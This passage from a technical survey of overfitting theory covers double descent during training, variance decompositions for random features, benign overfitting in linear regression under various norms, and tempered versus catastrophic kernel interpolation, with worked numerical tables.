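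For methods with no penalty to tune, a cruder remedy is to discard some data. Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating multiple descents*, fit the chosen method to subsamples of various sizes and use held-out data to pick the best size. Under mild conditions, the resulting risk at ratio γ approaches the lowest risk the original method attains at any ratio of at least γ. In the isotropic example, if there are 1,000 examples and 1,100 features, the best subsample size is about 608, which lowers the excess risk from 10.45 to 3.47. Discarding data helps whenever γ is between 0.78 and 1.81. In the paper's simulations, averaging the fits from several subsamples reduced the risk further.

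### Peaks during training

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again while a single model trains. In deep networks, this happens most clearly when some labels are wrong. One early conjecture was that longer training raises a model's effective complexity, so it crosses the same threshold as adding parameters does. Heckel and Yilmaz give a different explanation.

When n is much larger than p, the sample eigenvalues are close to the population eigenvalues λ_i. In the gradient-flow limit, their formula for the excess risk is a sum over directions of

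U_i(t) = λ_iθ_i² e^(−2tλ_i) + (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−tλ_i))².

Each U_i falls and then rises, and strong directions reach their minimum first. If the model begins to overfit in a strong direction before it has learned much in a weak one, the total rises for a while.

In the table, one direction has an eigenvalue of 1 and a signal variance of 1, and the other has an eigenvalue of 0.01 and a signal variance of 4. The noise adds σ²/n = 1 to each direction when training is complete.

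| Time t | Strong direction | Weak direction | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 3.77 | 4.67 |
| 160 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| ∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Stopping at the first rise in test error would give a risk of 4.44 instead of 1.80. Even at the best stopping time, the strong direction has overfitted completely. Heckel and Yilmaz show that the lowest possible risk is achieved by giving each direction its own step size, so that all directions reach their minimum risk at the same time. Here the weak direction needs a step size about 230 times as large, and the risk then falls to 1.30. Nobody knows the right step sizes in practice, so Heckel and Yilmaz suggest tuning them like other hyperparameters.

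This kind of double descent occurs in models with far fewer parameters than examples and does not involve an interpolation threshold. It requires signal and noise spread over directions that the model learns at very different speeds. Heckel and Yilmaz also trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% random labels. Its variance rose throughout training, whereas variance peaks and then falls as model size increases. The convolutional layers learned faster than the final layer, and changing the layers' step sizes removed the second peak and lowered the best test error.

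Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, followed training for much longer. They gave wrong labels to 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained three fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers. All three first learned the correctly labelled images, within 100 to 300 passes through the data, and fitted the wrong labels later. In the largest network, the test loss rose while it learned the wrong labels, then began to fall after about 7,000 passes. The two smaller networks showed no second descent in a million passes, although they eventually fitted the wrong labels just as well.

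The linear theory predicts that a model learns the clean labels first if the true classes vary along strong directions and the label errors are spread over many weak ones. The second descent is harder to explain. Kubo and colleagues measured the average activity in each hidden layer and found that, in the deeper layers, images with wrong labels became increasingly separate from correctly labelled images of the same class. This separation is a change in the features, which a fixed spectral filter cannot produce. However, the separation was about as strong in the middle-sized network, so it cannot fully explain the second descent. The three networks also differ in both depth and total size, so the experiment does not show which matters.

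### Which source of randomness causes the peak

So far the variance has come only from label noise, with the features held fixed. In a model with random features, such as a network that trains only its last layer, the initial weights are random too. Researchers have disagreed about which source of randomness causes the peak.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that the disagreement comes from how the variance is split. The usual method fixes one random quantity, measures the variance that remains, and attributes the rest of the total to the fixed quantity. The result can depend on which quantity is fixed. Suppose a prediction is the product PD, where P depends on the initial weights, D depends on the data, and each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Fixing D leaves the full variance of 1,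 so the method attributes all of it to the initial weights, but if P is fixed instead, the method attributes all of it to the data.

Their alternative treats both sources alike:

V_P = Var E[ŷ | P], V_D = Var E[ŷ | D], V_PD = Var ŷ − V_P − V_D.

In the example, V_P and V_D are zero and V_PD is 1, so all the variance comes from the interaction. Averaging the predictions over many values of either P or D removes it.

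Adlam and Pennington calculate these terms exactly for ridge regression on random features, in the limit where the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of features grow in proportion. Without a penalty, the bias falls steadily as the model gets wider and stays finite at the threshold. The terms that diverge there are the interaction between the initial weights and the sampled inputs, and the three-way interaction of these with the label noise. The peak therefore occurs even without label noise, though noise makes it worse. Averaging predictions over many initialisations or many training sets removes the peak.

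The misspecified linear model helps explain this result. A finite set of random features cannot represent the target exactly, and the part it misses acts as label noise. That part depends on the random weights, and its values in the training set depend on the sampled inputs, so the error arises from both sources together. If one holds the weights and inputs fixed and counts only actual label noise as variance, the same error appears as a bias that diverges at the threshold. Both decompositions give the same total risk, but the symmetric one is more useful for deciding what to average over.

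### Counting effective parameters

Double descent seems to contradict the classical trade-off, in which a more complex model has less bias and more variance. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth et al., 2023) argues that the contradiction comes from measuring complexity by the raw number of parameters, and that the test error curve is U-shaped when plotted against the effective number of parameters instead.

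Ordinary least squares with p parameters has an in-sample variance of σ²p/n, so multiplying that variance by n/σ² gives p. Applying the same rule to the variance on new inputs gives an effective parameter count of nv. In the isotropic example, v = γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and v = 1/(γ − 1) above it, so adding features past the threshold makes the model simpler in this sense. With 1,000 examples, the effective count is 1,000 for a model with 2,000 features and 100 for one with 11,000.

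Substituting γ = 1 + 1/v into the risk above the threshold gives

excess risk = r²/(1 + v) + σ²v.

As v grows, the bias falls and the variance rises, as in a classical trade-off. Their sum is U-shaped in v, with its minimum at v = √(r²/σ²) − 1. Adding features to the model decreases v, and the second descent is the resulting fall in the sum along the right-hand side of the U.

The effective count does not determine the risk by itself. With 1,000 examples, a model with 500 features and a model with 2,000 features both have an effective count of 1,000. Their variance is the same, but the excess risk in the table is 1.0 for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger one, because the larger model has lost half of the squared signal. This kind of effective count measures how strongly a fit responds to noise, but not how much of the target it misses, which depends on where the signal lies.

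## Benign overfitting

Past the peak of double descent, a minimum-norm fit can predict well even though it still reproduces every label, including the noise. Researchers call this overfitting benign if the fit's excess risk tends to zero as the sample grows. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows which covariance spectra allow this. The spectrum must have many low-variance directions to absorb the noise, but their total variance must be small, or they absorb the signal too.

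### Ten strong directions and ten thousand weak ones

Suppose there are 100 examples and 10,010 independent features. Ten features have variance 1 and contain all the signal, while the other 10,000 have variance 0.001.

The weak features of one training input form a vector of squared length about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The inner product of two such vectors has mean zero and standard deviation √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular. Adding e/10 times one example's weak vector to the coefficients therefore raises that example's prediction by about e and leaves the other training predictions almost unchanged. This adds about e²/10 to the coefficients' squared length.

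The weak features must fit whatever the strong ones leave unexplained. The norm this requires acts on the strong features as the hidden penalty described earlier. That penalty is the total weak variance divided by n, or 10/100 = 0.1, so the fit keeps about 91% of the least-squares estimate in the strong directions and puts the remaining noise into the weak ones.

That remaining noise adds little error to the prediction at a new input. The new weak vector has an inner product of about ±0.1 with each training weak vector, so an error e in one label changes the prediction by about 0.1 × e/10 = 0.01e. Together, the noise in the 100 labels adds a variance of about 0.01σ².

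The effective-ridge formulas give more precise figures. With λ = 0, κ solves

10/(1 + κ) + 10/(0.001 + κ) = 100,

which gives κ = 0.109 and df₂ = 8.96. Writing r² for ‖β₀‖²,

variance = 8.96σ²/(100 − 8.96) = 0.098σ²,

squared bias = [κ/(1 + κ)]² r²/(1 − 0.0896) = 0.0106r².

About 0.089σ² of the interpolator's variance comes from the strong directions and 0.009σ² from the weak ones. Ordinary regression on the ten strong features alone has no bias and a variance of 10σ²/90 = 0.111σ², but it requires knowing which ten to use. The interpolator has less variance because of its hidden penalty. Its excess risk, which also includes bias, is lower than that of ordinary regression if r² is below about 1.2σ².

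This overfitting is benign because the variance and squared bias both go to zero as n grows. With ten eigenvalues of 1 and n² eigenvalues of 10/n², the variance falls roughly as 11σ²/n and the squared bias as 100r²/n². The example is the case n = 100.

### Two effective ranks

For a general spectrum λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, Bartlett and colleagues describe the part beyond the k strongest directions by two effective ranks:

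r_k = (∑_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (∑_{i>k} λ_i)² / ∑_{i>k} λ_i².

If the m remaining directions are equally strong, both ranks equal m. Otherwise both are smaller than m, and R_k lies between r_k and r_k².

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b > 1 is a constant that depends only on the tails of the input distribution. From that point on, the weak vectors of the training inputs are close enough to perpendicular, and similar enough in length, to act as a ridge penalty. The theorem assumes that the input components along the population eigenvectors are independent with tails no heavier than Gaussian, and that the linear model is correct. If k* is below a certain fraction of n, the variance of the minimum-norm fit is, up to constant factors in both directions,

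σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

If k* is above that fraction, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ².

The term k*/n comes from fitting the strong directions, each of which adds a noise variance of about σ²/n, as in ordinary regression. The term n/R_{k*} comes from the noise spread over the weak directions, whose total variance is T = ∑_{i>k*} λ_i. Fitting an error e in one label adds e/T times that example's projection onto the weak directions to the coefficient vector. The inner product of this projection with that of a new example has variance ∑_{i>k*} λ_i². Summing over the n labels gives nσ² ∑_{i>k*} λ_i²/T², which is nσ²/R_{k*}.

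In the example, r₉ = 11 and r₁₀ = 10,000, so k* = 10 for any b up to 100. R₁₀ is also 10,000, so k*/n + n/R_{k*} = 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, close to the 0.098 computed above.

The next table keeps the ten strong features and the total weak variance of 10, but varies the number of weak features that share that variance.

| Weak features | Variance of each | k/n + n/R_k, k = 10 | Variance ÷ σ² | Squared bias ÷ r² |
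|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.198 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.101 | 0.089 | 0.011 |

Having twice as many parameters as examples is not enough to make overfitting benign. With 200 weak features, the weak vectors of 100 inputs overlap substantially, and the label noise adds an error at new inputs as large as the noise itself. Increasing the number of weak features beyond 10,000 helps little, because almost all the variance then comes from the ten strong directions.

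### Learning the signal

A small variance is not enough for a low excess risk, because the weak features can absorb signal as easily as noise. Tsigler and Bartlett bound the squared bias, up to constant factors, by

∑_{i>k} λ_iθ_i² + (T/n)² ∑_{i≤k} θ_i²/λ_i,

where θ_i is the signal along the i-th population eigenvector. The first term means that the fit may lose all the signal in the weak directions. The second is the shrinkage of the strong directions by the hidden penalty T/n. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.01r², close to the 0.0106r² from the effective-ridge formula.

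The earlier bound by Bartlett and colleagues is much looser. It is proportional to √(r₀/n) when r₀ < n, where r₀ is the total variance of the inputs divided by their largest eigenvalue. In the example, r₀ = 20, and the bound is 0.45r² even without its constant. But it can be applied without knowing where the signal lies. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and r₀/n tends to zero, the bias vanishes for every target of bounded length. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that this condition is necessary up to a logarithmic factor, in the sense that without it some targets of any given length have a large excess risk.

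Raising the variance of the 10,000 weak features from 0.001 to 0.01 shows why the signal needs a separate condition. R₁₀ is still 10,000, but the hidden penalty rises from 0.1 to 1. The fit's variance falls to 0.034σ², while its squared bias rises from 0.011r² to 0.27r² because it now keeps less than half of the signal in the strong directions.

### Which spectra qualify

Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero. The first condition requires the sum of the eigenvalues to stay small, and the last two require the eigenvalues to fall slowly. Two families of spectra show how hard it is to satisfy both requirements.

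The first is a fixed spectrum in infinitely many dimensions,

λ_i = i^(−α) (log(i + 1))^(−β).

An exact fit is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. If α < 1, or α = 1 and β ≤ 1, the total variance is infinite. If α > 1, the eigenvalues beyond the k-th add up to about k^(1−α)/(α − 1), so r_k is about k/(α − 1). Then r_k reaches bn only when k is about (α − 1)bn, so k* stays a fixed fraction of n as n grows. The power-law spectra used earlier to compare ridge with gradient flow all have α > 1, so an exact fit is not benign for any of them.

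Even in the narrow case that qualifies as benign, the variance falls very slowly as n grows. When α = 1 and β > 1, r_k grows as k log k, and both k*/n and n/R_{k*} fall only as 1/log n. Increasing n from a thousand to a million would roughly halve the variance.

In the second family, the number of features p_n grows with the sample:

λ_i = γ_i + ε_n for i ≤ p_n, and 0 otherwise,

where γ_i decays exponentially. This is what happens when a little independent noise of variance ε_n contaminates every feature. The spectrum is benign exactly when p_n/n tends to infinity and the total added variance, ε_n p_n, is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The lower limit is there because k* is roughly the number of directions in which γ_i exceeds ε_n p_n/n, which grows as log(n/(ε_n p_n)). With p_n = n² and ε_n = 1/n², the excess risk is of order (log n)/n.

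Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting is typical when data have a large but finite dimension and unusual when they come from a fixed infinite-dimensional distribution. This matters for kernel interpolation because many kernels have a fixed infinite spectrum.

### Noise stored and noise expressed

Every interpolator has zero training error, so no measurement on the training labels can distinguish a benign interpolator from a harmful one. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) makes this precise for classification by defining storage and expression. Storage is how much someone who knows the training inputs could learn about their labels by examining the trained model. Every interpolator stores the same amount, n times the entropy of a label given its input, because its predictions at the training inputs reveal the labels. Expression is the entropy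 of the prediction at a new input when the training set is redrawn. It is zero if every training set leads to the same prediction.

In a synthetic task with 4,096 examples and 15% wrong labels, an exact fit stores about 2,437 bits of label noise. A one-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, expresses 0.642 bits per prediction, and its error rate is 12.5 percentage points above the lowest possible. A random forest that fits the same labels almost perfectly expresses 0.045 bits per prediction, and its error rate is 0.5 points above the lowest possible.

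For squared loss, Nikolaou shows that expression, suitably scaled, is the ordinary variance. For minimum-norm regression, it equals the variance term that Bartlett and colleagues bound, so in the linear case the framework reinterprets their theorem without changing its predictions. The fit to the ten strong and ten thousand weak features reproduces noise of variance σ² at the training inputs but expresses only 0.098σ² at new ones. But low expression does not guarantee low excess risk. When the weak features have variance 0.01, the fit expresses just 0.034σ² but loses half the signal.

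### Regularisation can still do better

Benign overfitting means that the excess risk vanishes as the sample size grows, but interpolation may not be the best choice at any given size. The next table applies the effective-ridge formulas to the original example, with errors in units of σ².

| Signal r²/σ² | Predict zero | Minimum norm | Best ridge | Best penalty λ | Least squares on the strong ten |
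|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.9 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.16 | 0.34 | −0.07 | 0.111 |

With a weak signal, the interpolator is barely better than predicting zero, and a positive penalty halves its error. With a strong signal, the hidden penalty of about 0.1 causes most of the error, and a negative penalty removes much of that error. The interpolator is close to the best ridge fit only in the middle row, where the hidden penalty is about right.

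Regularisation can also succeed where interpolation fails. If λ_i = e^(−γi) with γ = n^(−1/3), then r_k is about n^(1/3) for every k, so it never reaches bn, and the excess risk of the interpolating fit stays above a constant times σ². Tsigler and Bartlett show that a ridge penalty of about e^(−n^(1/3)) makes the excess risk vanish for targets with bounded coefficients. At n = 1,000, that penalty is about 0.00005.

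Average risk also doesn't show how likely an unusually bad sample is. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, study independent features of equal variance, with p/n tending to a constant other than 1. The probability that the minimum-norm risk exceeds its limit by a fixed amount falls as e^(−cn log n) for some constant c. For ridge with a fixed positive penalty, it falls at least as fast as e^(−cn²). One very small sample eigenvalue is enough to ruin the unpenalised fit, whereas ridge limits the effect of any one eigenvalue. A lower bound of the same n log n form holds for every exact linear interpolator, so none of them can match the ridge rate.

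For fixed n and p, the probability that the variance term exceeds x falls roughly as x^(−(|p−n|+1)/2). With nine more features than examples, doubling x makes this 32 times less likely. With thousands more, large variance terms are practically impossible, so they are mainly a risk near the interpolation threshold. These theorems also assume equal-variance features, which do not have a benign spectrum.

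### Alignment between the target and the spectrum

In the running example the signal lies entirely in the strong directions. Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, vary both the position of the signal and the strength of those directions. Their inputs have variance 1 + γ in one direction, the spike, and variance 1 in all the others, with p/n tending to c > 1. For a target of length 1, their exact formula for the excess risk simplifies to

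(1 + γ)c(c − 1)/(c + γ)² + σ²/(c − 1) if the target lies along the spike,

1 − 1/c + σ²/(c − 1) if it is perpendicular to the spike.

The table gives the squared bias for c = 100. Label noise adds about 0.01σ² in every case.

| Spike strength γ | Target along the spike | Share of signal variance missed | Target perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 97% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 25% | 0.99 |
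| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.01% | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | under 0.001% | 0.99 |

As the spike gets stronger, the risk first rises sharply and then falls sharply. Aligning the target with the spike lowers the risk only if γ > c(c − 2), which is 9,800 here. As c grows, overfitting is benign only if the target lies along the spike and γ grows faster than c². If γ grows without limit but more slowly than c², the risk for the aligned target tends to infinity, which Li and Sonthalia classify as catastrophic.

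That label depends on how the target is scaled. The target's length is fixed, so a stronger spike also increases the variance of the signal. At γ = 100, the signal has variance 101, and the fit explains three-quarters of it. If the signal variance were held at 1, the risk would never diverge, and the squared bias would vanish whenever γ grew faster than c. Regardless of scaling, the fit recovers almost none of a target perpendicular to the spike, however strong the spike is.

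### When the linear model is only approximate

The guarantees so far assume that the average label at each input is a linear function of the features. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, shows that without this assumption the minimum-norm fit generally converges to the wrong linear rule.

This is because absorbing a label takes smaller weak coefficients when its input has a longer weak vector. The strong coefficients therefore come from a weighted regression, in which each example's squared residual is divided by the squared length of its weak vector. If the linear model is correct, any such weighting gives the same strong coefficients in the limit, but otherwise the weights can affect them.

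Suppose a single strong feature x takes the values ±1 and ±2 equally often, and the label is x|x| plus noise. The best linear rule has coefficient E[xy]/E[x²] = 4.5/2.5 = 1.8. Let the weak vector have squared length 10 when x = ±1 and 40 when x = ±2. The weighted regression then gives

(1/10 + 8/40)/(1/10 + 4/40) = 1.5.

The excess risk tends to 0.3² × 2.5 = 0.225, and more data does not remove it. Even the best linear rule has an error of 0.4 beyond the noise. If the weak vectors all had the same length, as they nearly do in the running example, the fit would converge to 1.8.

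Shamir also shows that overfitting cannot be benign for every loss function at once. The minimum-norm interpolator is the same fit under squared and absolute loss, because it has zero training error under both. But the mean label minimizes expected squared loss, while the median minimizes expected absolute loss. When the noise is skewed, the mean and median differ, so one fit cannot converge to both. Benign overfitting is easier to achieve in classification, because only the sign of the prediction has to be right. Shamir proves that it occurs there for a wide range of input distributions with some label noise.

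### Other norms and non-Gaussian inputs

Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other optimisers can find exact fits that minimise other norms. The minimum ℓ_q-norm interpolator minimises ∑|b_j|^q among exact fits. As q tends to infinity, it becomes the fit with the smallest possible largest absolute coefficient. The optimiser Adam finds this fit in some settings.

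Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove that benign overfitting can occur for every q > 1, without assuming Gaussian inputs. They show that the cost of absorbing the typical residual in a large number of weak features depends almost entirely on its Euclidean length, whichever of these norms defines the cost. The strong features therefore still get approximately a least-squares fit. Take k strong features that contain all the signal and m weak features of variance s², and let q′ = q/(q − 1). Up to logarithmic factors, overfitting is benign if

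s² m^(2/q′) k^(max(2/q − 1, 0)) ≪ n ≪ m^(min(2/q′, 1)).

The left-hand condition preserves the signal, and the right-hand condition spreads the noise thinly enough. For q = 2, they reduce to s²m ≪ n ≪ m, which agrees with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. In the running example, the values are 10 ≪ 100 ≪ 10,000.

For q = ∞, the left-hand side becomes s²m² = 100,000, so the condition fails badly. The 10,000 weak features can fit 100 labels of typical size 1 with no coefficient above about 0.04. Using them keeps this norm small, so they absorb most of the signal. As q approaches 1, the right-hand condition becomes the difficult one to satisfy. With q = 1.1 and 100 examples, it requires far more than 10¹¹ weak features.

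At q = 1, whether overfitting is benign depends on the shape of the input distribution as well as its covariance. With Gaussian inputs and suitable variances, it is benign. Barzilai and Shamir replace the Gaussian features with random signs of the same variance and construct a noise distribution for which, with probability at least 1/5, the excess risk is at least σ²(log n)/9. With enough sign features, every pattern of n signs appears among the columns of X, and the minimum norm needed to fit a residual vector then depends only on its largest absolute entry. The strong coefficients therefore minimise the largest error instead of the average squared error, so a few extreme labels can determine them.

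This construction needs more than 2n × 2ⁿ features, which is 42 million for 20 examples. But Barzilai and Shamir also found that the q = 1 interpolator was clearly worse than those for q = 2 and q = ∞ in a less contrived simulation. They drew 75 values of a single variable z, used 2,000 features of the form cos(jz)/j, and set the label to cos(3z) plus noise.

A norm that favours sparse coefficients can still help when the target is sparse. In *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) review earlier results for n² independent Gaussian features of equal variance, only one of which affects the label. The Euclidean interpolator loses nearly all the signal in this setting. The q = 1 interpolator recovers it, but its excess risk falls only as σ²/log n because it also concentrates the noise on a few coefficients.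 A q slightly above 1 spreads the noise more widely and brings the excess risk close to σ²/n, up to logarithmic factors. Adamczak and colleagues prove upper bounds for every q between 1 and infinity, including for several classes of non-Gaussian inputs. These bounds also depend on how well the signal aligns with the strong features.

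## Kernel interpolation with noisy labels in fixed dimension

Benign overfitting requires many weak directions to absorb the noise, and common kernels have too few of them when the input dimension d stays fixed as the sample grows. The excess risk of an exact fit to noisy labels therefore levels off above zero or grows without limit, depending on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

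*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by the limit of their expected test error as n grows. This error includes the noise in the new label, so it is at least σ².

| Regime | Limit of the test error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | σ² | Kernel ridge regression, averaging the nearest log n labels |
| Tempered | Finite but above σ² | Copying the nearest label, interpolation with a Laplace kernel |
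| Catastrophic | Infinite | Interpolation with a Gaussian kernel, least squares at p = n |

The nearest-neighbour rule copies the noise in each label, so its excess risk tends to σ². Averaging over a growing number of neighbours removes the noise, but the fit no longer matches every label. For classification, Mallinar and colleagues call overfitting catastrophic if the classifier becomes no better than random guessing. They found tempered overfitting in image networks trained to an exact fit.

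### Power-law eigenvalues

A kernel's population directions are functions of the input, called eigenfunctions. The eigenfunctions φ_i are orthogonal and have mean square 1, and the kernel's features are √λ_i φ_i(z). Mallinar and colleagues apply the effective-ridge formulas to these features. Without a penalty, κ solves df₁(κ) = n, and the variance is σ² df₂/(n − df₂).

Suppose λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1. For small κ, an integral closely approximates the sum in df₁:

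df₁(κ) = ∑ 1/(1 + κi^α) ≈ ∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + κx^α).

Substituting x = κ^(−1/α)z takes κ out of the integral, so df₁ is proportional to κ^(−1/α). For any spectrum, differentiating df₁ also gives

df₁ − df₂ = ∑ κλ_i/(λ_i + κ)² = −κ × d(df₁)/dκ.

For the power law, the right-hand side is df₁/α. Since df₁ = n, it follows that df₂ = n(1 − 1/α), and

variance = σ² × n(1 − 1/α)/(n/α) = (α − 1)σ².

If the labels are pure noise, this is the whole excess risk, and the test error is ασ². Most other targets have the same limit, because κ falls as n^(−α) and the squared bias tends to zero.

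More data does not reduce the variance because df₂ grows in proportion to n. The variance equals that of ordinary least squares with (1 − 1/α)n features.

If the eigenvalues fall as e^(−i), df₁ is about log(1/κ) − 1/2. The identity then gives df₁ − df₂ = 1, so df₂ = n − 1 and the variance is (n − 1)σ², which makes overfitting catastrophic. Mallinar and colleagues prove that, under these formulas, overfitting is also catastrophic for any spectrum that falls at least as fast as i^(−log i). At the other extreme, their formulas reproduce the benign case found by Bartlett and colleagues, in which eigenvalues fall only slightly faster than 1/i.

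Mallinar and colleagues checked the power-law result by simulating regression on 10,000 Gaussian features with σ² = 1. With 1,024 examples, the test error was close to α for each exponent they tried.

### The cost of overfitting

A high test error can come from a hard target as well as from fitting noise. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, isolate the effect of fitting noise by dividing the interpolator's test error by that of the best ridge fit. They call this ratio the cost of overfitting.

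In the effective-ridge formulas, the test error is

[n/(n − df₂)] × [σ² + κ² ∑ λ_iθ_i²/(λ_i + κ)²].

The first factor is at least 1. Among non-negative penalties, λ = 0 gives the smallest κ and therefore the smallest second factor. The test error of the best ridge fit is therefore at least the second factor at λ = 0, so the cost of overfitting is at most n/(n − df₂), evaluated at λ = 0, for any target. If tuned ridge is consistent, the cost tends to the same limit as this bound.

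Zhou and colleagues then show how to find the regime without solving for κ. The criterion uses the effective rank r_k, which is the sum of the eigenvalues beyond the k-th divided by the largest of them. For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues, the limit of k/r_k as k grows determines the limit of n/(n − df₂):

| Limit of k/r_k | Limit of n/(n − df₂) | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
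| 0 | 1 | Benign |
| Positive and finite | Finite, above 1 | Tempered |
| Infinite | Infinite | Catastrophic |

When λ_i = i^(−α), r_k is about k/(α − 1), so k/r_k tends to α − 1. The excess risk divided by σ² has the same limit. When λ_i = e^(−i), r_k is about 1.58 for every k, so k/r_k grows without limit. For the benign spectrum i^(−1)(log i)^(−β) with β > 1, k/r_k falls to zero slowly, as (β − 1)/log k.

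### Laplace, ReLU and Gaussian kernels

The Laplace kernel is exp(−‖z − z′‖/w), where w is its width. Its eigenvalues fall as i^(−(d+1)/d), so α = 1 + 1/d and the predicted excess risk is σ²/d. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network with ReLU activations, max(0, x), has eigenvalues that fall at the same rate when the inputs lie on a sphere. Interpolation with either kernel is therefore tempered, and its predicted excess risk falls as d grows.

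The Gaussian kernel is smoother, and its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, so interpolation is catastrophic. Mallinar and colleagues give the decay as e^(−i^(2/d)), and the identity above then implies that the excess risk grows in proportion to n^(2/d). In ten dimensions, the excess risk would grow tenfold if the number of examples grew 100,000-fold.

To test these predictions, Mallinar and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from spheres of various dimensions and used standard normal noise as the labels, so the correct prediction was zero everywhere. As the sample grew, the Laplace interpolator's error levelled off, while the Gaussian interpolator's error eventually rose. Raising the dimension lowered the Gaussian interpolator's error at a given sample size and delayed the rise. On a 1,000-dimensional sphere, they saw no divergence with up to a million examples. In a separate experiment,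 the Laplace kernel's excess error fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the dimension.

They also fitted the Gaussian kernel with a ridge parameter of 0.1, which is λ = 0.1/n when the objective includes the factor 1/n. The error of this fit fell towards zero.

### How little regularisation is enough

Even a penalty as small as λ = 0.1/n is far larger than the effective ridge of the interpolator. With eigenvalues i^(−2) and 1,000 examples, the effective ridge is κ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the penalty is 10⁻⁴. The table gives the excess risk divided by σ² for pure-noise labels, according to the effective-ridge formulas.

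| Examples | i^(−2), λ = 0 | i^(−2), λ = 0.1/n | e^(−i), λ = 0 | e^(−i), λ = 0.1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 99 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.078 | 999 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 9,999 | 0.001 |

With the penalty, κ is at least 0.1/n. The number of eigenvalues above that level grows only as √n for the power law and as log n for the exponential spectrum, so df₂/n tends to zero. The exponential spectrum, which was catastrophic without a penalty, now has the lower risk of the two because its eigenvalues fall below κ sooner. The bias also vanishes, because the penalty shrinks as n grows. If λ stayed constant, the bias would remain.

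For a power-law spectrum, the penalty must shrink more slowly than n^(−α), because a smaller penalty is negligible compared with the interpolator's κ. Equivalently, gradient flow must stop before a time of order n^α, when it starts to fit the weakest sample directions. For the Laplace kernel with d = 2, that time is of order n^1.5.

*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves that the damage persists beyond these thresholds, so a method can overfit harmfully without matching every label. The theorem covers inputs on a sphere and kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs and have power-law spectra of the Sobolev type described below. If λ is at most of order n^(−α) and the stopping time is at least of order n^α, the expected excess risk stays above a constant times σ².

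### What holds without Gaussian eigenfunctions

The formulas of Mallinar and Zhou assume that replacing the eigenfunction values with independent Gaussian variables would not change the expected test error. Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that the eigenfunctions of common kernels are far from Gaussian. For one-dimensional Gaussian inputs and the kernel exp(−3(z − z′)²/8), the third and higher absolute moments of the i-th eigenfunction grow without limit as i increases. On the sphere, the first eigenfunction of a kernel that depends only on inner products is usually constant, so its mean is not zero.

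The assumption can give the wrong constant. For example, in one dimension, the Laplace interpolator approaches straight lines between neighbouring training points as the sample grows. At a fraction u of the way between two points, the noise in the prediction has variance [(1 − u)² + u²]σ², which averages to 2σ²/3 over the interval. The formula correctly implies that the overfitting is tempered, but it gives an excess risk of σ², which is 50% too high.

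Several proofs avoid the assumption by using the geometry of the training points. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, show that Laplace interpolation is inconsistent in any fixed odd dimension. No choice of kernel width helps, even one based on the data. Their argument compares the width with the typical distance between neighbouring training points, which is about n^(−1/d):

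- **Wide kernels.** The fit passes through the noisy labels but is too smooth to return to the true function immediately. It stays wrong within a distance of order n^(−1/d) of most training points. Each of these neighbourhoods has volume of order 1/n, and there are of order n of them, so together they cover a constant share of the input space.
- **Narrow kernels.** If the kernel is much narrower than the spacing, the fit drops towards zero between training points and misses much of the signal.

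Haas and colleagues extend the wide-kernel argument to Sobolev spaces, whose norms measure the size of a function by its derivatives up to some order s. The Laplace kernel's norm penalises derivatives up to order (d + 1)/2. For s between d/2 and 3d/4, they prove that a fit is inconsistent if its training error is at least a fixed fraction below σ² and its norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolator's. Ridge regression and gradient flow always satisfy the norm condition. Haas and colleagues also prove that overfitting with ReLU neural tangent kernels is inconsistent.

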